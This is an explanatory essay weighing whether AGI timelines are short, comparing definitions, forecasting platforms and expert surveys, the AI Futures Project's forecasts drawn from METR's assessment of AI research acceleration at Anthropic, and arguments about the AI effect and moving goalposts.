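# Are AGI timelines short? The evidence from forecasts, expert surveys and shifting definitions of general intelligence

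## What AGI forecasts ask and how to read them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explicitly aims to build it. Researchers, hobby forecasters and traders publish estimates of when it will arrive, which people in the field call timelines. A proper timeline spreads probability over many years, though most readers see only a single date.

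Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asks *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* About 1,900 people have answered, and their pooled estimate in early December 2026 was April 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert answer of 2050 from a survey in April and May of that year. Part of this twenty-year gap reflects disagreement about the technology, but the two groups were also predicting different events, and the 2050 date depends on a condition that the 2030 date does not.

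### Five definitions

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This works as a mission statement but is a poor forecasting target. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The charter also doesn't specify whether the systems must do physical work, such as nursing, building and driving, which makes up a good deal of valuable work. It sets no limit on what the systems may cost and doesn't specify who decides whether the definition has been met. OpenAI's chief executive has not made the definition more precise since. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission without defining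 AGI.

Surveys of AI researchers need something firmer. The group AI Impacts has used the same two definitions since its 2016 survey, which appeared as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". For full automation of labour (FAOL), the same must hold for every occupation. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". A law that kept human surgeons in their jobs would therefore delay neither date. (The RAND review describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment. The wording of the question rules that out, although Grace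 and colleagues suspect that some respondents read it the same way.)

The 2023 respondents put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116, although the two should arrive close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. One difference in the questions is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the 2047 date does not account for the risk of a world war or a research ban. This seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap, and Grace and colleagues do not claim to know what does.

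The abbreviation HLMI is defined differently in different surveys, so a date for it means little unless the reader knows which survey it came from. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, it stands for human-level machine intelligence, and the bar is lower because machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

The 2050 figure uses a newer definition, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Here AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, so a system that costs three times as much as an accountant could count here but not under HLMI.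 The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would arrive, so a long argument among experts over whether some system qualifies would delay the date.

Metaculus uses a checklist of items that an outsider could check. A single unified system must pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, a conversation in text, images and audio in which human judges actively try to identify the machine. It must also show general robotic skill, answer questions across many academic fields and solve programming problems. The robotics item makes the test harder than LEAP's in one respect, because a system that could do every desk job would still fail if it couldn't handle objects. But the test is much easier in another respect, since no item requires the system to hold a job or complete a project lasting several months.

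| Definition | What the system must do | Physical work | Cost limit | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unclear | None | Not required |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Beat workers at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | Not required |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Beat workers in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | Not required |
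| LEAP | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of tasks in every desk occupation | Excluded | Five times human labour | Must be on sale |
| Metaculus checklist | Pass a fixed set of tests | One robotics item | None | Public announcement only |

None of these definitions requires AI to have changed the economy. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, businesses build it into their work, and society changes measurably. On their account, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains from electricity across American manufacturing came two to four decades after it was first adopted. The lag for AI could be far shorter because software spreads faster than wiring, but a forecast of when a capability will exist does not give a date for measurable changes in society.

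Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different timelines, so agreeing on a definition of AGI would not settle every disagreement about timelines.

### Markets, platforms and surveys

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI, as the contract defines it, arrives before 2030 trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. People who think the chance is below 30% sell, which pushes it down. The price at which buying and selling balance is a rough probability, and traders make money if they are right. Distant events have a drawback, because traders' money is tied up in the contract until someone can settle it.

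The forecasting platform Metaculus collects probabilities directly from its users, without any trading, and publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Users compete for scores and a public track record, with cash prizes in some tournaments. The scoring has to reward honesty, which the most obvious rule doesn't do. Under that rule, given as an example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's score equals the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes an event is 80% likely, reporting 80% earns her an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but exaggerating to 100% earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. Under a "proper" scoring rule, she gets the best average score by reporting what she believes. With a logarithmic rule, for instance, a report of *p* earns an average of 0.8 ln *p* + 0.2 ln(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.8.

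Users receive their scores only after the question resolves, when administrators judge the outcome against the written conditions, called resolution criteria. The AGI question is scheduled to resolve on December 24, 2199, or earlier if a system passes the tests before then. Users who expect AGI to arrive late may therefore never receive a score.

Surveys choose their respondents by expertise. Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. Such respondents know the technology, but they do not build up a forecasting record or stake anything on their answers. A panel such as LEAP surveys the same members repeatedly, which helps to distinguish changes in their views from changes in who responds. For example, 264 of its experts and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments)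 answered the same question about AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026.

The way a survey asks its question can greatly change the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probability of HLMI by each. The first method put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the published estimate of 2047 gives them equal weight.

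Researchers then have to combine the respondents' answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and took the mean of all the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the same data, merging the HLMI and FAOL answers into one estimate and taking the median curve. His 50% year is 2073, and any difference from the original results comes from the analysis, not from new answers. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but more confidence in merging the two questions, which stops readers from picking whichever one suits them.

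Merging can also hide whether a wide spread comes from experts who are each unsure or from confident experts who contradict each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the spread in LEAP's early rounds to each. The FAOL answers are a more extreme case. For the years around 2080 to 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so the average is close to almost nobody's answer.

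### Median, quartiles and conditions

Take an invented forecaster, writing at the start of 2027, with these beliefs about AGI under some fixed definition:

| AGI arrives by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2034 | 40% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2070 | 75% |
| 2100 | 80% |

The remaining 20% covers later dates and never.

Her median is 2040, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. This is not a prediction that it will arrive in 2040, and she thinks arrival is more likely in any single year before 2031. Her quartiles, the years by which she gives AGI a 25% and a 75% chance of having arrived, are 2030 and 2070, so she gives even odds that it arrives between them. The lower quartile is 10 years before the median and the upper quartile is 30 years after it. Nearly all AGI forecasts have this asymmetry, called skew, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than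 today but could arrive very late. In a real forecast, the Metaculus question in February 2025, the lower quartile was 2026, the median 2030 and the upper quartile 2038. Forecasters gave a 1.7% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2199.

Now suppose an interviewer asks her when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives by 2100. This conditional forecast excludes her 20% chance that it won't, so her other probabilities scale up. Her 40% chance of AGI by 2034 becomes 50% (40% divided by 80%), which moves her median from 2040 to 2034 although her beliefs haven't changed. If the interviewer asks for an average date under the same assumption, the possibility of much later dates raises the answer to about 2043 (spreading her probability evenly within each interval). The same beliefs can thus produce a forecast of 2034, 2040 or 2043.

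Some forecast sources report an average and others a median. Manifold, a play-money market, hosts a copy of the Metaculus question and displays an "expected" date of 2036, which is an average. Comparing that date with a Metaculus median would overstate how far the two groups of forecasters differ.

LEAP's median date of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and the quartiles for the date, if it happens, are 2039 and 2065. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the unconditional median somewhere in the later 2050s. This is approximate, since the panellist with the median probability need not be the one with the median date. The Metaculus date of 2030 is unconditional, so the two sources differ by more than the 20 years between 2030 and 2050.

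Because a median alone leaves out so much, Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as the years when the probability reaches 20% and 80%. In his analysis of the researchers' answers, those years are 2048 and 2103.

### Two arguments for short timelines

The first argument for short timelines relies on the forecasts themselves. Platforms, markets and expert surveys draw on different people and methods, and their dates for AGI have moved much earlier over the past several years. Someone with no special insight should give weight to that shared direction and therefore take seriously the prospect that AGI is near.

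The second concerns the standard for AGI. Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop calling it intelligent and treat it as ordinary computing, a habit known as the AI effect. On this view, AGI looks distant mainly because the standard keeps rising, and anyone who kept to an earlier standard would conclude that machines are close to meeting it or have already passed it.

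## The case that forecasters now expect AGI within a few years

The argument from forecasts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Pooled forecasts by informed people are good evidence for someone who can't judge the technology herself.
2. These forecasts now centre on about 2030 or earlier.
3. AGI is therefore probably only a few years away.

"Probably" is doing modest work here. A median of 2030 leaves an even chance of a later date.

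### Why outsiders might trust forecasters

Most people cannot check the evidence on AI progress, partly because companies keep much of it secret. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI). Someone who looked only at the public models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, could conclude that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that conclusion. Outsiders therefore have some reason to listen to people who have seen more of the evidence.

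Pooling helps because individual forecasters differ so much, even when they work together. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used the same model to estimate when AI would take over coding at a leading company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives their medians as November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident this would have happened ranged from 2030 to 2070.

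Some forecasters can also point to their track records. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues are best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. According to the biographies they published with it, Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, and Kokotajlo's earlier predictions about AI have held up well. This is evidence of skill, although nobody's record includes a resolved question about the arrival of AGI.

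### How the Metaculus date has moved

The second premise leans heavily on one number, the median on Metaculus. Matthew Barnett wrote the question about general AI, which opened in August 2020. Since early 2025 its median has moved out and come back:

| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 4, 2030 | About 5 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
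| June 2026 | February 2033 | Under 7 years |
| December 6, 2026 | April 15, 2030 | Just over 3 years |

The latest date is only 11 days later than the one forecast in February 2025. In between, forecasters pushed the median back by three and a half years, and on Metaculus it was still February 2033 in June 2026. So this forecast has not moved steadily earlier, at least over the past two years.

Returning to the same date is still a bigger change than it looks. In February 2025 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, which has now passed. A forecaster who kept those beliefs, and learned nothing except that AGI hadn't arrived, would have to discard the first 25% and rescale the rest. Her new median would be around 2034, where the old curve reached 62.5%, halfway between its median and its upper quartile of 2038. To bring the date back to April 2030, forecasters must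 have seen evidence of faster progress, or else different people must be answering. (The number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 over the period, so the second explanation can't be excluded.)

The same effect explains some of the earlier drift to later dates, but probably not most of it. By October 2025 only eight months had passed, and eight uneventful months would have moved the median by perhaps a year or two.

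The swing since June, on the other hand, is smaller than it looks. The June quartiles were March 2029 and June 2041, so forecasters already gave AGI a more than 25% chance of arriving by April 2030. If their probability was spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median, that chance was about 32%. It is now 50%. This is a substantial rise, but the median date moved a long way because the probability curve is fairly flat in the early 2030s, so even a small change in probability shifts the median a lot.

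### The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts

The AI Futures Project now gives much earlier dates than Metaculus. It has published forecasts throughout 2026 and explains its reasoning in enough detail for readers to follow.

The title of *AI 2027* has misled many readers. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explained that 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) in their forecasts when they published the scenario. Their medians were somewhat later, as one would expect when forecasts are skewed toward later years.

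For most of 2026 the group concentrated on a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to measurements of time horizons by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had thought the horizon doubled every five and a half months, but data on new models persuaded him that four months was closer. He also judged that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year (at 80% reliability) rather than three, because Anthropic's Claude Opus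 4.6 had impressed him.

By August Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and the group had largely switched to a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. For the simplest forecast based on this measure, he put current uplift at 2x, assumed that the excess over 1x doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he also gave weight to other methods and to a fuller model.

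The answer depends heavily on the first input. METR had measured uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study it thought was biased downwards, while an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. The same calculation gives a date of spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04x and autumn 2027 if it starts from 4x. The gap of two and a half years comes entirely from uncertainty about how much AI was helping engineers at the time, rather than from different predictions about the future.

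### From METR's estimate to a forecast of 2027

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

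The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project's forecast, published five days later, starts from these two figures.

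**The speed-up due to AI.** In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI's own contribution is a speed-up of roughly 1.7x. This is 1x plus 80% of the 0.9 gain from 1x to 1.9x. The result shocked them, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at under 4%. In August the group had judged that the world was running behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but on the new estimate AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of it.

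If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, it must be speeding up researchers by considerably more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the reasoning for a doubling of overall progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power for training and because better algorithms get more out of it. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, it would have to become three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, a factor of 2.5 would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for further uncertainty.

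Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experimental computing).

If computing stays on its previous trend, making progress two to three times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Her final guess is that Anthropic's researchers are working as if they were about ten times faster.

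Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, which Cotra thinks matches surprisingly well. The match is weaker support than it seems, because METR had argued in a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports that the company's staff survey was poor evidence. METR cited the survey's small sample, its framing, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The required speed-up also depends heavily on the squaring step. If experimental computing matters more than Cotra assumes, the required speed-up is much larger than 10x, and at some point it is no longer believable that AI is behind most of the acceleration.

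**The extrapolations.** Lifland and colleagues then ask when AI will reach a milestone they call the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They use several methods:

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
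| Labour uplift | Speed-ups that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model | AI research feeding back into better AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulations that agree with METR's estimate | February 2027 |

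(Research taste is skill at judging which experiments are worth running.) The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so Lifland and colleagues reasonably think these methods could predict progress that is too slow. Staff reports could err in the other direction.

The toy model comes from Tom Davidson, and its date holds only if AI can keep accelerating its own software progress without more hardware. Davidson is cautious about whether it can. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he becomes much more confident that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderately more confident that a runaway process will follow. He argues that a doubling of progress refutes the view of some economists that a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent even this much acceleration, but not the more plausible view that the shortage will start to limit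 acceleration later.

The filtered model's dates deserve the most caution. The group's main model runs many simulations with different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 and looked at when those runs reached the milestone. This is a legitimate way to update a model on new data, but the runs they kept come from the extreme tail of a model that had just been badly wrong, and in such runs everything tends to go fast at once. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later. They have several ideas about why the model failed but say they reached no strong conclusion.

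All of the contributors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI because it would outperform the best human experts at virtually every task. It is closer to AGI than a Superhuman AI Researcher, which might still be very bad at other work, such as accountancy. The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI is also stricter in one way than LEAP's definition, which requires only better work than a professional at the 90th percentile.

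Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. The group is calling for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments took this advice, AGI could arrive in the 2030s without proving the forecasts wrong. The Metaculus date has no such condition, and its checklist includes robotics, so the two sources may differ less about the technology than their dates suggest.

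### How much the November evidence can bear

The public evidence for the 2027 forecast is thin, and the people who produced it acknowledge this. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. As Cotra points out, Anthropic also withheld the reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot check the inference that AI made the company faster.

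The public evidence is sensitive to the choice of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If 1.4x were right and AI were responsible for 80% of the gain, AI's contribution would be about 1.3x. That is the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and would have given forecasters little reason to change their forecasts.

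The 1.4x estimate isn't necessarily better, because METR saw the withheld evidence and still settled on about 2x, though it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Lorica thinks the central finding is significant despite its limits, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't see the withheld documents, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of them.

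Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work, but did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

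Designing a good evaluation is a normal part of an AI researcher's job. If public models can't yet produce one that METR's staff would use, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 requires either rapid improvement in judgement or unreleased models that already have much better judgement. Either is possible, but there is reason to expect judgement to lag behind coding. Companies train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and much harder when it takes a person months to find out whether a research direction was any good.

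Mowshowitz accepts most of the group's reasoning but expects a somewhat later date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He notes that when progress feeds on itself, small differences in the rate of acceleration produce large differences in the date. He also thinks people should have been less surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace of internal progress for months, and that many of the November updates only corrected an earlier failure to listen.

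If he is right, informed forecasters were slow to use public information and then moved together when METR confirmed it, which complicates the first premise. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment the biggest single influence on their new forecast. Cotra and Davidson were also responding to it, and Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's post among the factors that bring its date forward. Pooling forecasts works because the errors of separate forecasters partly cancel. When several forecasters rely on the same redacted document about one company, an error in that document affects them all, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

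In the second premise, "forecasters" means Metaculus users and people who follow AI progress closely. The LEAP experts and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed are also informed, and they give later dates. Without a reason to prefer the first group, the premise describes only part of the evidence.

### Even long timelines are now short

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues for urgency in a way that doesn't depend on choosing between these groups. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) compares today's forecasts with those of about a decade ago, when it was bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might appear in the first half of the century. She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the view that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

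Cotra's own forecasts show the change on a smaller scale. In 2020 her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, was about 2050. Two years later, before the release of ChatGPT, she wrote that her timelines had become considerably shorter.

Toner argues that by 2025 mainstream timelines had narrowed to roughly three to twenty years. *Broad Timelines*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives examples from both ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. At the long end, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

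Toner's range is a little too narrow. LEAP's median of 2050 lies outside it, even before allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. But her argument still holds, because planning depends on the chance of an early arrival as well as on the median. The LEAP answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In 2016, a bold essay used 8,500 words to defend half that probability over a longer period. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a fairly sceptical panel now assigns more probability to early AGI than that essay did.

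In the older debate, as Toner describes it, one side said that people should prepare for human-level AI because it would be enormously consequential and might be only a couple of decades away. The other side said it wasn't that close, so preparing would be a waste of time. Both positions made sense then, but the second no longer does if its supporters now expect human-level AI in fifteen or twenty years, since laws, international agreements and research fields can easily take that long to build. Toner concludes that work on technical safeguards and policy should start now.

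This argument is much more robust than the forecast of 2027. It would hold even if the Metaculus forecast moved by three years again, and it doesn't depend on whether METR's true figure is 1.4x or 2x. But it leaves open which preparations to make. A ten-year programme to train safety researchers would be useless if the AI Futures Project is right and well timed if Erdil is. Mowshowitz advises against relying entirely on either view. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027, and also if it has no fallback in case nothing does.

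The early scenarios arguably deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify. Fewer people have prepared for them, and it is easier to see what would help because AI systems and institutions would still look much as they do today. Work on a 2027 arrival is also more urgent than work on the later scenarios, which can wait a few years.

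## The case that AGI looks distant only because the standard keeps rising

The other argument for short timelines starts from the AI effect and doesn't depend on forecasters. The AI effect is people's tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. If this tendency is strong, AI could improve enormously and still look as far from general intelligence as before.

### Tesler's remark and its misquotation

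The best-known statement of the idea is a misquotation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually quoted as saying that "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler's online *CV* gives his actual words, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The altered version appears in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which made the remark famous as Tesler's Theorem. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence G. "Larry" Tesler* (2013) says the two men had been friends since their first week at university, so Hofstadter could easily have heard the remark first-hand.

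The misquotation can be true without anyone misjudging a machine. Researchers work on unsolved problems, and when they solve one, engineers in some other field take it over. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described this in *Machines Who Think* as an "odd paradox", because only the failures still count as AI. Even AI programmers lose interest in what already works. Bolter (1984) reported that they found chess and logic puzzles too mechanical.

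Tesler's own wording is about intelligence itself. Many people, he explains, define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* summarises a similar view from Hofstadter, that people downgrade a task to a mere mechanical ability when machines master it, which keeps humans distinct. In an essay for the website Edge, McCorduck also treated the definition of thinking as social rather than scientific. She had in mind a generation of intellectuals "who took their identity mainly from their intelligence".

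Alan Turing described something close to the AI effect in 1948, but with a different cause. He wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing. Someone who has worked out the rules behind a machine's behaviour feels little temptation to call it intelligent, while someone who hasn't may be impressed. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives this as one reason Turing wanted ordinary people, not experts on machines, to judge his test. But ordinary people make the opposite mistake and see intelligence where there is very little, which is called the ELIZA effect after a simple 1960s chatbot. Turing's observation explains why the two observers disagree, but it doesn't settle which of them is right.

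*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) offers a third explanation, that people reserve the word "intelligence" for abilities that are both valuable and rare. Its example comes from outside AI. Arithmetic was prominent in early intelligence tests, such as the psychologist Thurstone's from 1938, but lost that place after calculating machines became common. Arithmetic was still as valuable as ever, but calculators had made it easy to come by.

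The three explanations make different predictions about language models. On Turing's explanation, the effect should be fairly weak, because nobody can explain in detail how these models produce their answers. Tesler's predicts a strong effect, since few abilities matter more to people's idea of themselves than language. Gonçalves clearly thinks the effect is strong, and asks who, before machines mastered language, "would have claimed that language learning and use require no intelligence".

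### The missing premise about pace

People who complain about moving goalposts often run three claims together:

- People reclassify capabilities as ordinary once machines have them.
- By standards that people used to hold, today's AI already counts as generally intelligent.
- AGI, as forecasters define it, is near.

To establish reclassification, one has to show that people changed their minds because a machine succeeded, and not because its success taught them something about the task. Hofstadter's own view of chess shows how hard it is to separate the two. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quotes his 1979 guess that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored and ask to talk about poetry. When a program that couldn't discuss poetry beat the world champion, it was reasonable to conclude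 that chess required less than he had thought.

The claim about older standards requires a written standard and evidence that a current system meets it. Popular versions tend to omit the written standard. Deni Ellis Béchard's Scientific American article opens with a friend's claim that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. This is plausible as a guess about first impressions, but it is much less clear, and impossible to check, whether those people would still say so after using the system at work for a month.

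Neither claim gives a date for AGI. Suppose that AGI under some fixed definition requires 100 separate abilities and that machines have 70 of them. Suppose also that the public dismisses all 70 as mere computing, and that a standard from 1990 listed only 50 abilities, all of which machines now have. Then people do reclassify abilities that machines gain, and today's AI is general by the 1990 standard. Both claims are true, but AGI is three years away if machines gain ten abilities a year, and thirty years away if the last 30 are harder and arrive at one a year.

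Tesler noticed the AI effect around 1970. McCorduck wrote that people hotly debated whether machines could think throughout the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, "until the answer was, Of course". A reader who took either observation as a sign that AGI was close would have been wrong by decades.

The AI effect can undermine one bad reason for expecting AGI to be distant. Someone who thinks the field has achieved little, because each achievement turned out not to be "real" intelligence, has probably underestimated its progress. Correcting that mistake should make her more open to an early date. To conclude that an early date is probable, she also needs a premise about speed, such as that machines will keep gaining abilities at the recent rate and that the remaining ones aren't much harder. METR's measurements of time horizons and of the acceleration at Anthropic are evidence for such a premise. But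 the AI Futures Project relies on the same measurements, so the goalpost argument adds less independent support to the forecasts than it first appears to.

### The claim that AGI arrived in 2023

Some people go further and say that AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the best-known early case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They argued that generality is what matters. Earlier systems each did one job. MYCIN, from the 1970s, dealt with bacterial infections, and Deep Blue played chess. Language models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, work in dozens of languages and do many kinds of task. They could also pick up a new task from an instruction or a few examples, so they could do things their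 designers had never planned.

The essay compares these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but it was already general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think a model that invents citations and makes arithmetic mistakes can also be general. Fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which they consider a separate project.

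They gave four reasons why commentators were reluctant to agree: healthy scepticism about tests, commitment to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the belief that humans are special is the AI effect as Tesler understood it. They largely shared the scepticism about tests, since a person who passes a law exam can usually do much else that a lawyer does, whereas a company may have tuned its model to that type of question. In response to critics with rival theories, they argued that how a system was built is irrelevant if it passes a good test, and that researchers should amend a test that proves inadequate. This rule is sensible, but it permits some changes to a test after a machine has passed it.

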